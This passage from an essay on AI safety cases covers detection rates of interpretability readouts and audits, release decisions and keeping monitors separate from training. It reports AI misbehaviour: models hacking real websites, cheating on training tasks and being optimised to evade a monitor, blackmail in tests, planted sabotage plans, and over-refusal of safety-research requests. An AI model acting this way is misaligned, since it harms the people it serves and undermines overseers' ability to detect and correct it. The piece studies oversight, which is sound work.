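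He is more sceptical that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. The company had run an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Nobody noticed until a large review some time later. A detection rate measured in an experiment depends on somebody looking at the output, so the rate in practice will be lower if nobody does.

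The required detection rate also depends on who decides what C and L are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered all its models in February, concluded that continuing to develop and release them passed a cost-benefit test for society because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Replying to a similar conclusion in August, Mowshowitz says the company obviously can't be objective about this. A developer bears most of the burden of a delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the full loss is 1,000C but the developer counts only 50C of it, it will accept a readout with a detection rate of 83% when the public would need 99.1%.

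### What a safety case would have to state

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic tried something close to this in a 2025 pilot risk report, which it revised several times with an internal stress-testing team and with METR. Both groups of reviewers saw evidence that the public did not. They agreed with the company's estimate of the risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Reviewers can share a developer's conclusion for their own reasons, so a safety case should state how much its conclusion depends on each piece of evidence.

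If a safety case uses a readout as one piece of evidence, it first has to specify what the readout's coverage is a percentage of. For a decision about sabotage, the relevant figure is the percentage of models with a sabotage plan in which auditors would find the plan, not the percentage of variance explained.

The developer then has to explain how it estimated that figure. Suppose auditors inspected 30 models with planted sabotage plans and found 27 of the plans. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 76%. If the loss is 50 times the cost of delay, a clean reading has to bring the chance of danger below 2% before the developer can release the model. A clean reading leaves a 1.2% chance if the detection rate is 90%, but 2.7%, which is too high for release, if the rate is 76%. The safety case should give both detection rates and explain why the planted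 plans resemble the ones that might arise naturally.

Next, the developer has to identify in the safety case the other checks that would catch the readout's misses. Suppose a separate behavioural audit of the same 30 models found two of the three plans that the readout had missed. The two checks together then missed one plan in 30, and their joint miss rate could be as high as about 15%. If each check has an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, two clean results leave at most a 1.8% chance of danger. The developer could then release the model even on the pessimistic figure. This calculation requires results from both checks on the same models.

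Finally, the safety case has to state whether the readout influenced training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* contains a good example. The company said it does not train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning, but gave two exceptions. It had used filters that could see earlier models' reasoning to select some training data. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error had also exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculated rewards.

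Anthropic acts on what its monitors and audits find, so they still influence training indirectly. To limit this, it keeps three sets of examples separate, like the training, validation and test data in machine learning. The monitors and audits serve as the test set. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a small evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to compare possible fixes. The data for the fix comes from a third source. The audit can then help show whether the fix works on cases that nobody used to design it.

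One of Anthropic's experiments shows why this separation matters. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of models cheating on training tasks, all of which its training monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every kind of cheating as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the kinds of cheating were rated less than severe. This monitor reads text, so the figure may not apply to a readout of activations. But a safety case that cites a detection rate measured before such optimization could be far too optimistic about the resulting model.

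Statements about training also need regular revision. According to the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the exposure of reasoning affected 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, lower than April's figure of 8%, but it also affected several other models. Anthropic said it had found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them.

### Finding a problem and fixing it

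A developer can learn from a true finding that something is wrong but may not learn how to fix it. For example, Shone and Dunlap's 2026 result on hazardous knowledge shows that a developer could see the problem in the model's neurons, apply a standard correction, and end up hiding the knowledge instead of removing it.

Anthropic has had a similar experience with behavioural problems. When its models refused too many requests for help with safety research, the company showed that features of writing style were causing the refusals, traced them to an imbalance between two sets of training data, and corrected it. It took several months to address its models' tendency to blackmail in some tests, using training data very different from the tests. It deliberately left other issues alone, such as models reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it hadn't studied the causes well enough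 to design a principled fix.

Whether to hold a release also depends on how long the correction takes, since C is the cost of the whole delay. Suppose each month of delay costs a twentieth of the possible loss, and an alarm from a readout with a 20% detection rate raises the chance of danger to 31%. Holding the release is then just worth it if the developer can fix the problem in six months, which costs 30% of the loss, but not if the fix takes seven months, which costs 35%. The developer should spend the first weeks checking whether the alarm is correct. If those checks raise the chance of danger to 80%, even a 15-month delay would be justified.

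If nobody knows how to fix the problem, the developer can still limit the model's access, add monitoring for the behaviour, or cancel the release. After an attempted fix, the developer should check the model with new behavioural tests and a readout held in reserve, because they may have used the original readout to choose the fix.
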